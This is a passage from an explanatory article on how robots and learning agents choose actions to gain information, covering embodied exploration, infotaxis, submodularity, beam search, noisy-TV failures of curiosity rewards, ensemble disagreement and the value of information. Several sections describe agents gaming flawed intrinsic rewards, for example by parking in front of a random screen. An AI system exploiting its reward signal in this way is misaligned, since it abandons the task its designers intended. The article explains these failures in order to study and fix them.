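The two right-hand columns differ because one concerns $\theta$ itself and the other concerns the estimate the robot uses to predict the result of the next push. A single slide makes all the low values of $\theta$ much less likely, but it moves the estimate only from 1/2 to 2/3. Averaging $D(\theta\,\|\,\hat\theta)$ over the robot's belief before it pushes gives $H(o)-\bar H(o\mid\theta)$, the expected information gain about $\theta$. The robot therefore expects its missing information about pushing the box to total 0.279 bits, of which the first push should remove 0.082. Later pushes remove the rest in ever smaller amounts. The two measures agree when the robot knows that the box always responds the same way but not which way,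 because one push then removes the whole bit.

### Three kinds of world

Little and Sommer tested their agents in 200 random examples of each of three kinds of world. Dense Worlds have 10 states and 4 actions, and any action can lead to any state. Mazes have 36 rooms in a six-by-six grid. The four actions are unreliable moves in the four directions, and 30 transporters in the walls send the agent back to a single base room. 1-2-3 Worlds have 20 states and 3 actions: the first action always leads to the same place, the second to one of two places and the third to one of three. One state is a particularly common destination, so agents keep ending up there. (The 2013 version gives 1-2-3 Worlds 10 states but reports the same results, so one of the two figures may be a misprint.)

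Little and Sommer expected an agent that chose its actions at random to perform worst. For an upper limit, they used an agent without a body, which could jump to any state before each action. Greedy choice is the best policy for this agent because what it learns about one entry in the table gives it no information about the others, and the gain from each entry shrinks with every observation. An ordinary greedy agent uses the same score but can choose only among the actions available in its current state. Little and Sommer plotted the missing information of these two agents over time and defined the embodiment index as the relative difference between the areas under the two curves. An index of zero would mean that having a body did not slow the greedy agent's learning.

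| | Dense Worlds | Mazes | 1-2-3 Worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embodiment index | 0.02 | 2.59 | 1.27 |
| Greedy choice compared with random actions | No better | No better | Better |
| Ten-step lookahead compared with greedy choice | Little left to gain | Much better | Moderately better |

In Dense Worlds, even random actions soon take the agent everywhere, so it doesn't need to plan. In mazes it does. A greedy agent compares only the four moves from its present room, and when it knows all four well, it chooses among tiny gains even though an unexplored corridor may begin three rooms away. The transporters then return it to the base room, which it already knows. Across individual worlds, the embodiment index was higher where randomly moving agents tended to gather in a few states.

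For lookahead, Little and Sommer used value iteration, a method that starts at the end of the plan and works backwards. With $Q_0(a,s)=\mathrm{PIG}(a,s)$, each further step of lookahead gives

$$Q_{n+1}(a,s)=\mathrm{PIG}(a,s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat\theta_{as}(s')\max_{a'}Q_n(a',s').$$

An action's score is its own predicted gain plus the best score available from the states it is likely to lead to. The factor $\gamma$ discounts later gains; it was 1 in the 2011 manuscript and 0.95 in the 2013 version. After ten rounds of this calculation, the agent takes the action with the highest score, then starts again from its new state.

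This planner predicts where its moves will lead using the same unfinished table it is trying to improve. To find out how much this hurts learning, Little and Sommer gave another agent the true probabilities, but only for planning. That agent learned faster only in Mazes, and its advantage was small compared with that of lookahead over greedy choice. Looking ten steps ahead was also enough in Mazes where the average journey between two rooms took more than ten steps. Little and Sommer suggest this is because informative rooms tend to be near each other, and because a planner can set out for a distant room on the chance of getting there early.

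Older exploration strategies did badly. Always taking the action tried least often in the current state was no better than acting at random in any of the worlds. Steering towards the least visited states helped in Mazes, though far less than lookahead did, and was worse than random in the other two worlds. In 1995, Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had proposed that an agent should reward itself for the latest change in its model and use Q-learning, a trial-and-error method, to learn which actions bring such rewards. In these tests their agent started more slowly than the random one and caught up later, as they had also reported.

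Little and Sommer then swapped the rewards and the methods of choosing actions to find the cause of the poor performance. Q-learning did no better with predicted information gain as its reward, so trial-and-error learning caused most of the problem. Storck's reward with ten-step lookahead matched predicted gain in Mazes but did worse in 1-2-3 Worlds, probably because of actions that always lead to the same place. Trying such an action once changes the model a great deal and leaves nothing more to learn, but a reward based on the latest change still favors repeating it.

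Measuring only missing information would favor agents trained to reduce it, so Little and Sommer also stopped the agents at intervals and used their models to plan two other kinds of task, reaching a given state quickly and collecting rewards scattered over the states. Only the agent that combined predicted gain with lookahead was always among the best. In the 2013 version, it also outperformed BOSS, an agent that explored by choosing destinations and travelling to them.

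The study has several acknowledged limits. It gave each agent the correct prior and left exploration under a false prior to future work, although agents in Dense Worlds and Mazes could learn one parameter of the prior as they explored. The computation needed to predict gains can grow with the square of the number of states, so a large world needs approximations, such as learned networks in place of tables. Value iteration also assumes that rewards stay fixed, whereas information gains shrink as the agent collects them. The resulting error can be large. For the robot with the box, a plan to push ten times would score 0.82 bits, although the expected missing information is only 0.279 bits at the start. Discounting later gains and replanning after every step both hide part of this error.

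### Infotaxis: when greedy choice works

Greedy choice can also do very well in the same kind of calculation. In 2007 Vergassola and colleagues asked how an animal might find the source of a smell in turbulent air. The smell arrives in separate whiffs with long gaps between them, so the animal cannot just move towards stronger concentrations. In their proposed strategy, infotaxis, the searcher keeps a belief about where the source is and always makes the move it expects to yield the most information about that location. The searcher knows how often it should detect the smell at any distance from the source. It is therefore uncertain only about the state, whereas Little and Sommer's agent is uncertain only about the model.

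Loisy and Eloy tested infotaxis on grids with one to four dimensions, with no wind to indicate the direction of the source. Infotaxis failed in less than 0.1% of searches in almost every setting. Simpler rules, such as moving to wherever the searcher was most likely to find the source next, typically failed in more than 1% of searches and sometimes in more than 10%.

To find out how much improvement was still possible, Loisy and Eloy trained neural networks until their performance stopped rising, which suggests but does not prove that they were close to optimal. Compared with infotaxis, the networks cut the average search time by 20–50% in one dimension and by 5–15% in two. The difference in one dimension comes from long periods without a whiff, when the infotactic searcher walks to one end of the line before turning round, while the trained one goes back and forth and extends its range each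 time. *Optimal policies for Bayesian olfactory search in turbulent flows* (2022) finds more generally that infotaxis is often excessively cautious.

Planning information gain several steps ahead saved the searcher up to 40% of its time on the smallest one-dimensional grid, but only 3–11% in two dimensions and about 3% in three. In one two-dimensional case, searches were slower with five steps of lookahead than with one. Planning further ahead for information does not help when information is the wrong goal, and the real goal here was to reach the source quickly. The exceptions to the low failure rate show this mismatch. When the source was strong and close, the searcher could work out its exact position from a distance. The entropy of its estimate was then zero, so no move could reduce it and the searcher had no reason to go to the source.

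Loisy and Eloy correct this with a score that includes distance. A belief with an entropy of $H$ bits is about as uncertain as an even split among $2^H$ cells, and checking that many cells one by one takes $(2^H-1)/2$ steps on average. They add the average distance $D$ to the source and minimise

$$J=\log_2\!\left(D+2^{H-1}-\tfrac12\right).$$

This searcher looks only one step ahead, yet it nearly equalled the trained networks in one and two dimensions. In three dimensions it was 2–3% faster than infotaxis. It was unreliable when the source was so weak that the searcher received hardly any whiffs. For a moving source, *Olfactory pursuit* (2026) instead mixes infotaxis with direct pursuit, with a weight that must be tuned for each type of movement.

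Vergassola and colleagues argued that infotaxis succeeds because whiffs arrive more often near the source, so a searcher that follows information gets closer to it. Loisy and Eloy instead argue that an agent can act well when it is nearly certain of the source's location, so the remaining search tends to be short when the agent's belief has low entropy. Searches in more dimensions start with more uncertainty, so reducing it remains the right thing to do for a larger part of the search.

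Neither argument applies to the maze. Little and Sommer point out that infotaxis is close to their greedy agent but seeks only the position of the source. Every cell the searcher enters provides some evidence about that position, and the amount changes gradually from cell to cell. In the maze, an action reveals only where it leads from the current room, so the immediate gain is a poor guide to what the agent could learn two doors away.

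### When greedy choice has a guarantee

A mathematical property called submodularity describes one large class of problems in which greedy choice cannot go badly wrong. It means diminishing returns: a reading adds at least as much to a small set of readings as to a larger set that contains the small one. In the notation of *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012), a score $F$ is submodular if

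$$F(A\cup X)-F(A)\ \ge\ F(A'\cup X)-F(A')$$

whenever $A'$ contains all of $A$ and $X$ is a reading in neither. Lifting the box had this property, since the first lift gave 0.531 bits and the second only 0.211.

Suppose an agent must choose a fixed number of readings, the score for no readings is zero, and an extra reading never lowers the score. If the score is also submodular, greedy choice achieves at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible score. This guarantee is useful because finding the best set of readings is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large case. *Efficient Informative Sensing using Multiple Robots* (2014) notes that the problem is NP-hard even if the robots can travel any distance.

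Information gain is submodular when the readings are independent once the unknown is fixed, as when a robot lifts one box repeatedly and its sensor's errors are independent. Otherwise, it may not be submodular. Suppose instead that the robot has two boxes, each equally likely to be heavy or light, and wants to know whether they weigh the same. Weighing one box gives no information about whether they match, but weighing the second then gives a full bit. A greedy robot would prefer a blurred glance at both boxes that gave it 0.03 bits to weighing either one.

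The guarantee also assumes that the agent chooses all its readings in advance. An active perceiver usually waits for each result before choosing again, and greedy information gain then loses the 63% guarantee (*Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, 2021). *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010) restores the guarantee for scores that show diminishing returns even when each choice depends on earlier results. In *Efficient Touch Based Localization through Submodularity* (2012), Javdani, Klingensmith and colleagues apply both ideas to a robot that locates an object by touching it. They attribute the success of greedy touching to entropy reduction being submodular under certain assumptions, but they base their new methods for choosing touches one at a time on adaptive submodularity. The value of information, which depends on how much it improves later decisions, is not submodular, because an agent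 may need several observations before it changes its mind about what to do (*Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, 2014).

A body breaks a further condition, because the agent can't freely choose which reading to add next. Suppose the robot can lift the box only from the far side, and walking there takes one action and reveals nothing. It has time for two actions. Another look from where it stands would yield 0.029 bits and the walk would yield none, so the greedy robot looks. It then faces the same choice and looks again. If the errors in the two looks are independent, it gains 0.057 bits in total. Walking and then lifting would have yielded 0.531 bits, so greedy choice achieves about 11% of the best result instead of 63%.

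Two steps of lookahead are enough to solve this example, but if the walk took ten actions, a planner with ten steps of lookahead would never start it.

### Beam search for mobile robots

A robot in a real building has too many possible routes to compare them all, and a fixed, short lookahead may miss the good ones. Beam search is a compromise in which the planner extends many partial routes at once and keeps only the most promising. The ordinary form keeps the best few routes of each length. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient Beam Search Algorithm for Active Perception in Mobile Robotics*, show that this can get stuck because the surviving routes may all lead into the same rewarding area, or even end at the same point. Their version keeps the best few routes to each place on the map. This lets a route that starts poorly survive if no better one reaches the same place, so the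 planner in the last example would keep the long walk round the box.

They also shorten the search by proving that, if every connection takes the same effort in both directions, the best route never travels along one twice in the same direction. Another route would visit all the same places with less effort. The best route may still pass through the same place twice, for instance at a junction of several dead ends.

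The planner measures gain as a count rather than in bits. Depending on the task, it counts the points the robot can collect or the small cubes of space (voxels) the robot has not yet seen. A plain count would keep the robot in territory it has already mapped, because the planner can't count what lies beyond the edge of the map. Qu and colleagues therefore score a route that ends at this edge as though the robot could keep collecting at the same rate until its time ran out. If the robot has 60 seconds left, a route to the edge that yields 20 points in 10 seconds scores 120, which beats a route through known rooms that would collect 100 points in the full 60 seconds. The unknown area may yield less than the route to it, but the robot replans once a second and can soon turn back.

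Qu and colleagues compared seven planners in eight simulated buildings, with ten runs of each. They divided each result by the highest total from four long runs.

| Task | Share of the highest total reached by the new planner |
|---|---|
| Collecting scattered points | 0.50 |
| Reconstructing surfaces | 0.49 |
| Exploring the whole space | 0.77 |

The new planner came first in all three tasks. In point collection, the hardest task, the next best planner reached 0.43 and the worst 0.22. The new planner kept only one route to each place, whereas ordinary beam search kept 100 routes at each length. One common alternative first picks the most rewarding places and then looks for the shortest tour of them. On the large test maps, it took more than 300 seconds of computing per run, compared with about one second for the new planner. All seven planners look several moves ahead, so the comparison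 doesn't measure how much a robot gains from looking ahead.

The planner also ran on the onboard computers of a four-legged robot, which mapped two laboratories, a cafeteria, an engine museum and an outdoor space. The trials show that the method is fast enough for a real robot, but Qu and colleagues did not run the other planners there, and they offer no proof that its routes are close to optimal. In the surface and exploration tasks, the planner adds up the counts for all the places on a route, so a voxel visible from three places counts three times. As with the robot that planned to push its box ten times, the same information is counted more than once. Keeping track of every voxel would correct this but make the planner too slow to replan as it moves.

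## Estimating information gain with neural networks

Little and Sommer's agents could calculate their predicted gain exactly because none of their worlds had more than 36 states. For an agent that learns from a camera, a table of counts would stay nearly empty, because even a small colour image of 64 by 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers and the agent will almost never receive the same image twice. A neural network has to replace the table. It predicts the next image, or a compressed description of it, from the current image and the action, and it can apply what it learned from one image to similar ones.

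When a neural network models the world, the agent's belief about how the world works is a probability distribution over every possible setting of the network's weights. *Variational Dynamic for Self-Supervised Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses one such network with 2.65 million weights. To calculate expected information gain, the agent must average over that distribution for every action it considers, and no formula gives that average exactly. The agent therefore needs an estimate that it can compute quickly enough to use at each step.

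Most agents use the estimate as an intrinsic reward. In reinforcement learning, an agent finds out by trial and error which actions lead to the most reward over time. Its total reward at each step is

$$r_t=r^{e}_t+\beta\,r^{i}_t,$$

where $r^e$ comes from an outside task, $r^i$ is the agent's own estimate of what it learned or will learn, and $\beta$ sets the balance. An agent with no task uses $r^i$ alone. Because it learns to collect rewards that lie many steps away, it may cross several dull rooms to reach an informative one. It also learns to exploit any flaw in the estimate. If some useless activity scores well, the agent will get better and better at finding it.

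### Prediction error and the noisy TV

In 1991 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for its prediction error,

$$r=\lVert f(s,a)-s'\rVert,$$

where $f(s,a)$ is the network's prediction after action $a$ in state $s$, and $s'$ is what the sensors then record. This takes almost no extra computation, since the agent needs the error anyway to train the network.

The trouble is what the error contains. If $m$ is the average of everything that could follow the action, the expected squared error is

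$$\mathbb{E}\lVert s'-f\rVert^2=\lVert m-f\rVert^2+\mathbb{E}\lVert s'-m\rVert^2.$$

Training can reduce the first part to zero but cannot reduce the second, so the agent is rewarded for the second part every time. A television that shows random images is therefore an endless source of reward. The network soon learns to predict an even grey, the best possible prediction, and is wrong by the same amount on every frame. The television is like the random lamp in the box example, except that the agent can now learn to go and stand in front of it. Burda and colleagues made this "noisy TV" the standard test in 2018.

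*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) measured how much random observations harm an agent that seeks out high prediction error. The test used a grid of 30 by 30 cells, each showing a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. Each cell in the left half has a fixed pattern, while the patterns in the right half are random on each visit. The agent starts on the border and has 35,000 steps to train a network that predicts a cell's pattern from its position. An agent that moved at random ended with an average error of 2.35 on the learnable cells in the left half. The agent that sought out high prediction error ended with 7.11, about what it would have got by predicting a value halfway between black and white for every pixel. It had abandoned the left half within the first few thousand steps.

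A common fix, dating from 2017, is to predict only the image features that help identify the agent's last action. A television playing by itself reveals nothing about the agent's actions, so these features exclude its static. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019) point out in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* that this fails if the agent holds the remote control, because changing the channel is then an action with a visible and unpredictable effect.

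### Learning progress

Schmidhuber's other proposal of 1991 was to reward the improvement in the prediction instead of the error. In its simplest form, the agent measures the error on a transition, trains the network on it once, and measures again:

$$r=e_{\text{before}}(s,a,s')-e_{\text{after}}(s,a,s').$$

An agent rewarded for improving its predictions should lose interest in static, because it can't get better at predicting it. In Bhaskara and Wang's grid, this reward worked far better than rewarding prediction error, but the agent's final error of 2.94 was still worse than with random movement. They attribute this to noise in the estimate of progress, which uses a single sample, and they expect progress on pure static to average zero.

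An agent rewarded for the drop in its network's prediction error after training on a frame can collect reward from noise if both errors are measured on that frame. Training pulls the prediction towards the frame whether or not there is anything to learn. Suppose a pixel is 0 or 1 at random and the network predicts 0.5. The pixel turns out to be 1, and training moves the prediction a tenth of the way, to 0.55. The error on that frame falls from 0.5 to 0.45, so the agent receives a reward of 0.05. If the pixel is 0 in the next frame, the prediction moves back to 0.495 and the reward is 0.055. The agent can continue like this indefinitely without predicting the pixel any better, while a pixel it has fully learned gives no reward. Measuring the second error on a fresh frame would remove the reward for noise on average.

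### Information gain about the weights

VIME (Variational Information Maximizing Exploration), which Houthooft and colleagues published in 2016, returned to the definition of information gain. Their network stores a mean and a standard deviation for each weight instead of a single number. Together these form an approximate belief $q$ about the weights, and the reward is how far an observation moves it:

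$$r=D(q_{\text{new}}\,\|\,q_{\text{old}}).$$

This reward is Bayesian surprise about the network's weights, so an agent that learns to maximize it learns to seek information gain. Random static stops producing reward once it no longer changes the agent's belief about those weights.

The main weakness of these estimates is that they rely on an approximate belief about the network's weights. Suppose a prediction depends on the sum of two weights, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the agent measures the sum with an error of 0.1. If the sum is 1, the weights could still be 3 and −2, or 0 and 1. A belief that treats the weights as independent can't represent the fact that they add up to 1. The usual way of fitting it shrinks both standard deviations to about 0.1, so the agent acts as if it knew each weight. Measuring their difference with the same error would yield 3.8 bits of information,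 but the agent would calculate only 0.8.

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, note that methods which maintain a belief over weights take a lot of computation and are hard to scale to images. This is the main reason researchers turned to ensembles.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a set of networks trained for the same job. Suppose the agent trains $K$ of them, with weights $w_1$ to $w_K$, and treats them as its entire belief, each with a probability of $1/K$. The second form of expected information gain then becomes

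$$\mathrm{EIG}(a)=H(o\mid a)-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}H(o\mid w_k,a).$$

If each network predicts a bell curve around its own best guess $\mu_k(a)$, and all the curves have the same fixed width, the subtracted term drops out of the ranking, as in maximum entropy sampling. What remains is the entropy of a mixture of $K$ bell curves. It has no simple formula, but it grows as the centres move apart, so the variance of the centres can stand in for it:

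$$r(a)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert\mu_k(a)-\bar\mu(a)\rVert^2,$$

where $\bar\mu$ is the average of the $K$ predictions. Pathak and colleagues used this reward in 2019, and Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, supplied the derivation.

An agent might have five networks that predict how many centimetres a push will slide a box. Instead of pushing the box, it could watch a screen whose brightness is random between 0 and 100.

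| Action | Five predictions | Disagreement | What happens | Squared error of the average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push an unfamiliar box | 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| Push a familiar box | 4.9, 5, 5, 5, 5.1 | 0.004 | 5 | 0 |
| Watch the random screen | 49.9, 50, 50, 50, 50.1 | 0.004 | Anything from 0 to 100 | 833 on average |
| Push a familiar-looking box that someone has glued down | 4.9, 5, 5, 5, 5.1 | 0.004 | 0 | 25 |

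Prediction error ranks the screen first by a wide margin. Disagreement ranks the unfamiliar box first. If slides vary with a standard deviation of 1 cm, pushing the box yields at most $\tfrac12\log_2(1+4)$, or 1.16 bits. The five networks agree about the screen because, after enough frames, each predicts the same average.

The networks also make the same prediction about the glued box, and it is wrong. Adding the same error to every prediction leaves the variance unchanged, so a shared mistake scores zero however large it is. The robot therefore has no reason to push that box, and it will never discover the mistake unless it pushes the box for some other reason. If the reward were prediction error instead, one accidental push would earn 25 and bring the robot back. Networks in an ensemble can easily make the same mistakes. Pathak and colleagues gave their five networks different starting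 weights and random subsets of the data, but all five had the same design and drew on the same experience. In the trials with a real robot arm, they also received the same features from one pretrained image network.

Dropping the subtracted term causes another error. If the slides on a rough floor had a standard deviation of 10 cm, the expected information gain from the same five predictions would be at most 0.03 bits, but the disagreement would still be 4.

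Pathak and colleagues tested the disagreement reward on handwritten digits. A picture of a 0 always led to another 0, while a picture of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. The prediction-error reward stayed higher for the 1s, but the disagreement reward fell almost to zero for both. In a simulated maze, the two rewards did about equally well without a television and remote control, but disagreement did better with them.

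Disagreement also has a practical advantage over the three older rewards, which can be computed only after the observation arrives. Its formula contains only predictions, so the agent can apply it to actions it has not taken. Sekar and colleagues used this in Plan2Explore, an agent that practises exploring inside its own world model. It simulates sequences of actions and scores them by the disagreement among five small networks before acting. After exploring 20 simulated control tasks without task rewards, it could learn the tasks almost as well as an agent that had received those rewards throughout.

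The overhead of an ensemble varies. *Variational Dynamic for Self-Supervised Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that the disagreement method's ensemble has 26.47 million weights, ten times as many as a single network. In Plan2Explore, the ensemble adds little overhead because its members predict only a compressed description of the next image.

### Subtracting the error that will remain

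Prediction error would be a good reward if the agent could subtract the irreducible part. Several recent methods train a second network to estimate that part.

In Learning Progress Monitoring, Hou and colleagues train an error model $g$ to predict how large the first network's error was before its latest update. The reward is

$$r=g(s,a)-\log(\text{current mean squared error}).$$

Here the current error comes from a frame that the network has not yet trained on, and $g$ gives an average over many frames. The random pixel therefore yields zero reward on average, whereas under simple learning progress it yielded reward indefinitely. On the handwritten digits, the reward for both kinds of transition reached zero after about 150 steps, compared with about 400 for a method that estimates the noise directly.

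Hou and colleagues prove that, under assumptions that include Gaussian noise, the reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain, and that one is zero exactly when the other is. They call the reward a monotone indicator of information gain, but the theorem does not establish this, because one action could still have a higher reward than another and a lower gain.

They also tested exploration with a simulated car in a valley. The noisy version adds a control that freezes the car and replaces its sensor readings with random numbers. The table gives the share of 100 combinations of position and speed that the agent visited, averaged over five runs.

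| Reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Prediction error on features related to the agent's actions | 90.9% | 12.8% |

The noise ruins the repaired version of prediction error, as expected from the argument about the remote control. Disagreement loses a third of its coverage, even though static should not affect it in the long run. The networks need many frames before they agree on an average, and until then their disagreement about the static still earns a reward. Learning Progress Monitoring holds up best, but its lead over disagreement is small compared with the variation between its own runs (a standard deviation of 14.6 points), and its robustness comes with clearly worse coverage when there is no noise.

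Bhaskara and Wang start from the improvement on everything the agent has seen so far. Added up over the whole of training, all the intermediate errors cancel, and each visit contributes its error at the time minus the error that will be left at the end. The agent can't know the final error, so a network called the critic estimates it:

$$r=e(s,a)-\text{critic}(s,a).$$

The critic's task is easier than the world model's, because it only has to learn how hard each cell is to predict. By step 400 of 35,000, its estimate for the random cells was within 5% of the correct value. The agent's final error on the learnable cells was 1.86, compared with 2.35 for random movement and 1.74 for an agent that was given the true noise level. In the last 5,000 steps, the agent spent 71% of its time in the learnable half, while the random agent spent 43%. Bhaskara and Wang left ensembles out of the comparison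 because they restricted it to rewards that need only one world model.

This reward can vanish too early. The critic trains on the error that remains just after each update. If something takes thousands of updates to learn, such as how a bunch of keys moves when a gripper shakes it, the error hardly changes from one update to the next. The critic will soon predict that error accurately, and the reward will vanish while nearly all the error is still reducible. Bhaskara and Wang regard this as a sensible use of a network with limited capacity, and they are right if the network would never have learned how the keys move.

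A learned baseline can help even without a source of static. In *Learning to See through Action*, Zarifis, Filntisis and colleagues (2026) trained a vision network on images collected by simulated robot arms. The arms' basic reward was the error in reconstructing each image. Adding the world model's raw prediction error to this reward reduced the vision network's final error by 6.8%, and measuring that prediction error against a learned baseline reduced it by 14.5%. Raw prediction error rewards large movements because they change the image more and so cause larger errors, and the baseline removes most of this incentive.

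### Scoring a whole path

Ensemble disagreement scores each step of an imagined path separately. If an agent plans to push the same unfamiliar box twice, it counts the full gain twice, as Qu and colleagues' planner did with voxels. Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, correct this with a reward they call Conditional Information Gain. For step $t$ of a path it is

$$r_t=\log\!\left(K_{tt}+\sigma^2d-\mathbf{k}^{\top}\tilde K^{-1}\mathbf{k}\right).$$

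$K_{tt}$ is the usual disagreement at that step, and $\sigma^2d$ is the noise summed over the $d$ features the networks predict. The vector $\mathbf{k}$ measures how closely the pattern of disagreement at this step matches the patterns at earlier steps, and $\tilde K$ contains the same comparisons among the earlier steps, with noise added. The subtracted term is the part of the disagreement that data from the earlier steps should already have removed.

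For the unfamiliar box in the table, the disagreement is 4 and the noise is 1, so the bracketed term is 5. The score in bits is half the base-2 logarithm of that term, which gives $\tfrac12\log_2 5$, or 1.16, for the first push. For a second push of the same box, the term falls to $5-4^2/5=1.8$ and the score falls to 0.42. Pushing a different box, on which the networks disagreed in an unrelated pattern, would score 1.16 again.

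A small ensemble limits this calculation because the only uncertainty it can represent is which network is right. With five networks, that is at most $\log_2 5$, or 2.3 bits. One detailed image could resolve all of it, leaving nothing to reward on the rest of the path. Joseph and colleagues avoid this limit by comparing each pair of steps with a single number, summed over all the features, but this discards some detail and means the score is no longer a strict bound on the information gain. When they left out this modification, exploration of a simulated maze stalled early.

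The experiments compared seven methods on twelve simulated tasks, five of which included a noisy TV, with five runs of each. Conditional Information Gain and Plan2Explore used identical ensembles, so any difference between them comes from the reward. In a chain of rooms, the new reward led to about ten times as many successes as Plan2Explore's. In the three noisy grid tasks, all the methods except these two fell to almost no successes. But in one maze without noise, a method that rewards variety among the states it visits succeeded about twice as often as Conditional Information Gain, and in an easy task with few objects, Plan2Explore finished first.

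### When the unknown is hidden from view

All these ensembles measure model uncertainty. A robot looking for the fridge in an unfamiliar kitchen has state uncertainty, which an ensemble can miss completely. Suppose five networks trained on squared error have all learned from many kitchens that the fridge is equally often on the left and the right. All five will predict the same blurred average of the two, so their disagreement will be close to zero, even though turning the camera would show which side the fridge is on.

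*EpicWorldModel* (Feng, Ost and colleagues, 2026) uses a single network that can produce different predictions from the same input. The network generates ten possible futures for each planned sequence of movements. For example, the fridge may be on the left in some and on the right in others. The variance among these futures is the exploration score. The planner searches for movements that bring the robot close to its goal and have a high exploration score.

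In simulated kitchens, with 60 attempts per method, a robot using a world model that predicts only one future reached the fridge 45% of the time. Predicting several futures raised this to 72%, and adding the exploration score raised it to 80%, so most of the improvement came from better prediction. The score helped when less than half of the fridge was visible at the start, raising successes from one in six attempts to five in six. When the fridge was in full view, successes fell from 21 in 22 to 19 in 22. These samples are small, but the pattern makes sense because a robot that can already see the fridge doesn't need to look around.

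The variance measures everything the network can't predict, including static. Feng and colleagues connect it to expected information gain by treating the random seed from which the network generates a future as the unknown. Given the seed, the future is fixed, so the subtracted term in the second form disappears and all unpredictability counts as information. But the seed is part of the simulation, not a fact about the kitchen. A television on the kitchen wall showing static would score at least as high as the unexplored corner behind it.

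### Exploring well without measuring information

In *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026) reward exploration without estimating information gain. They train two networks to map situations to points in an abstract space, one for the current state and action and the other for states the agent reached later. Training moves two points together if they come from the same stretch of experience and apart if they don't. The reward is the distance between the points for the present and a later state from the same stretch, so it is high when the current state and action predict later states poorly.

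In a simulated grid of 256 by 256 cells with a noisy TV region, the agent visited every cell. Its networks learn to match later states with earlier ones, and they learn to ignore the TV's static because it changes at every step and doesn't help with the matching. An agent can therefore resist a noisy TV because of how it represents what it sees, even if its reward doesn't separate reducible from irreducible uncertainty. However, the test included no rival method, and it measured where the agent went, not whether it would have collected the best data for a world model.

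The resistance also seems to apply only to noise in appearances. If the networks learned perfectly, the average reward would be

$$-D\big(p(\text{future}\mid s,a)\,\|\,p(\text{future})\big),$$

which is never above zero. It reaches zero when the current state and action carry no information about the future. A machine that transported the agent to a random place, drawn from all the places it usually visits, would earn this maximum every time, long after the agent had learned exactly how the machine behaved.

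### Novelty and empowerment

Two other intrinsic rewards are easy to confuse with information gain. Novelty rewards an agent for reaching states it has rarely visited, for example with a bonus of $1/\sqrt{n}$ on the $n$th visit. Empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, measures how much control the agent has over what it will sense next:

$$\mathcal{E}(s)=\max_{p(a)}I(a;s'\mid s).$$

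This is mutual information again, but between the agent's action and its result instead of between an observation and an unknown.

Suppose a robot can enter one of three rooms. It has never been in the storeroom, but it has an accurate plan of the room, and there is nothing inside to operate. It has been in the workshop 24 times but has never tried the lever there, which is equally likely to switch on a lamp or do nothing. It has been in the control room 99 times and knows that each of the eight buttons lights a different lamp.

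| Room | Novelty bonus for the next visit | Expected information gain (bits) | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storeroom | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Workshop | 0.2 | 1 | At most 1 |
| Control room | 0.1 | 0 | 3 |

Novelty sends the robot to the storeroom, information gain to the workshop and empowerment to the control room.

Novelty is the closest to information gain in practice, because unvisited places are often places the agent knows little about. With images, novelty depends on what counts as the same state. One widely used method, random network distillation, trains a network to copy the output of another network with fixed random weights. The trained network copies poorly on inputs unlike any it has trained on, so its error indicates novelty. When Bhaskara and Wang gave this method the agent's position in the grid, the final error was 2.22, slightly better than random movement. When they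 gave it the pixels instead, every frame of static was new and the final error was 6.84. Exact visit counts, which ignore the pixels, still gave a final error of 5.59. Time spent in random cells can't fully explain that result, since the agent that moved at random also spent more than half of its last 5,000 steps there.

The three rewards also change differently over time. The storeroom's bonus shrinks with each visit, while the control room offers 3 bits of empowerment as long as the buttons work. The robot learns all it can from the workshop by pulling the lever once, and after that information gain gives it no reason to prefer any of the three rooms.

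## When information is worth its cost

A robot that maximizes information gain can learn a lot that doesn't affect what it does. Suppose it has to carry a box whose label shows which of eight equally likely depots the box came from. Scanning the label removes 3 bits of uncertainty, more than five times the information the robot expects from a lift. But if every depot sends out as many heavy boxes as light ones, the robot will pick up the box the same way whatever the label shows. Separating reducible from irreducible uncertainty does not help here, because the depot, unlike the pattern of a random lamp, is a lasting fact that the robot can learn.

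### The value of information

Decision analysts judge an observation by how much it should improve later decisions. In 1966 Ronald Howard illustrated this with a construction company that could pay a spy to reveal its rivals' lowest bid. The most the company should pay is the profit it would expect if it learned that bid before making its own, minus the profit it would expect without the spy. In general, if an agent will choose a decision $d$ with a payoff $U(d,X)$ that depends on the unknown $X$, the value of information from an action $a$ is

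$$\mathrm{VOI}(a)=\sum_o P(o\mid a)\,\max_d \mathbb{E}[U(d,X)\mid o,a]-\max_d \mathbb{E}[U(d,X)].$$

The agent decides after seeing the observation in the first term and without seeing it in the second. If the same decision is best after every possible observation, the terms are equal and the information is worth nothing. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* notes that expected money is the usual measure of this value for someone indifferent to risk. For other people, analysts use the increase in expected utility or the highest price the person should pay for the information.

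Suppose the robot can carry the box with one arm or two. Using two arms is slow but always works, and earns 6 points. Using one arm earns 10 points if the box is light, but if the box is heavy, the robot drops it and loses 10. If the robot considers light and heavy equally likely, using one arm has an expected payoff of 0, so it uses both. It should switch to one arm only if the probability it assigns to the box being light rises above 0.8.

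The robot can also nudge the box. Suppose 60% of light boxes slide when nudged and no heavy ones do.

| Action | Expected information gain about the weight (bits) | Value of information (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Scan the label | 0 | 0 |
| Take a second look | 0.029 | 0 |
| Nudge the box | 0.396 | 1.2 |
| Lift the box | 0.531 | 1.0 |
| Learn the weight for certain | 1 | 2.0 |

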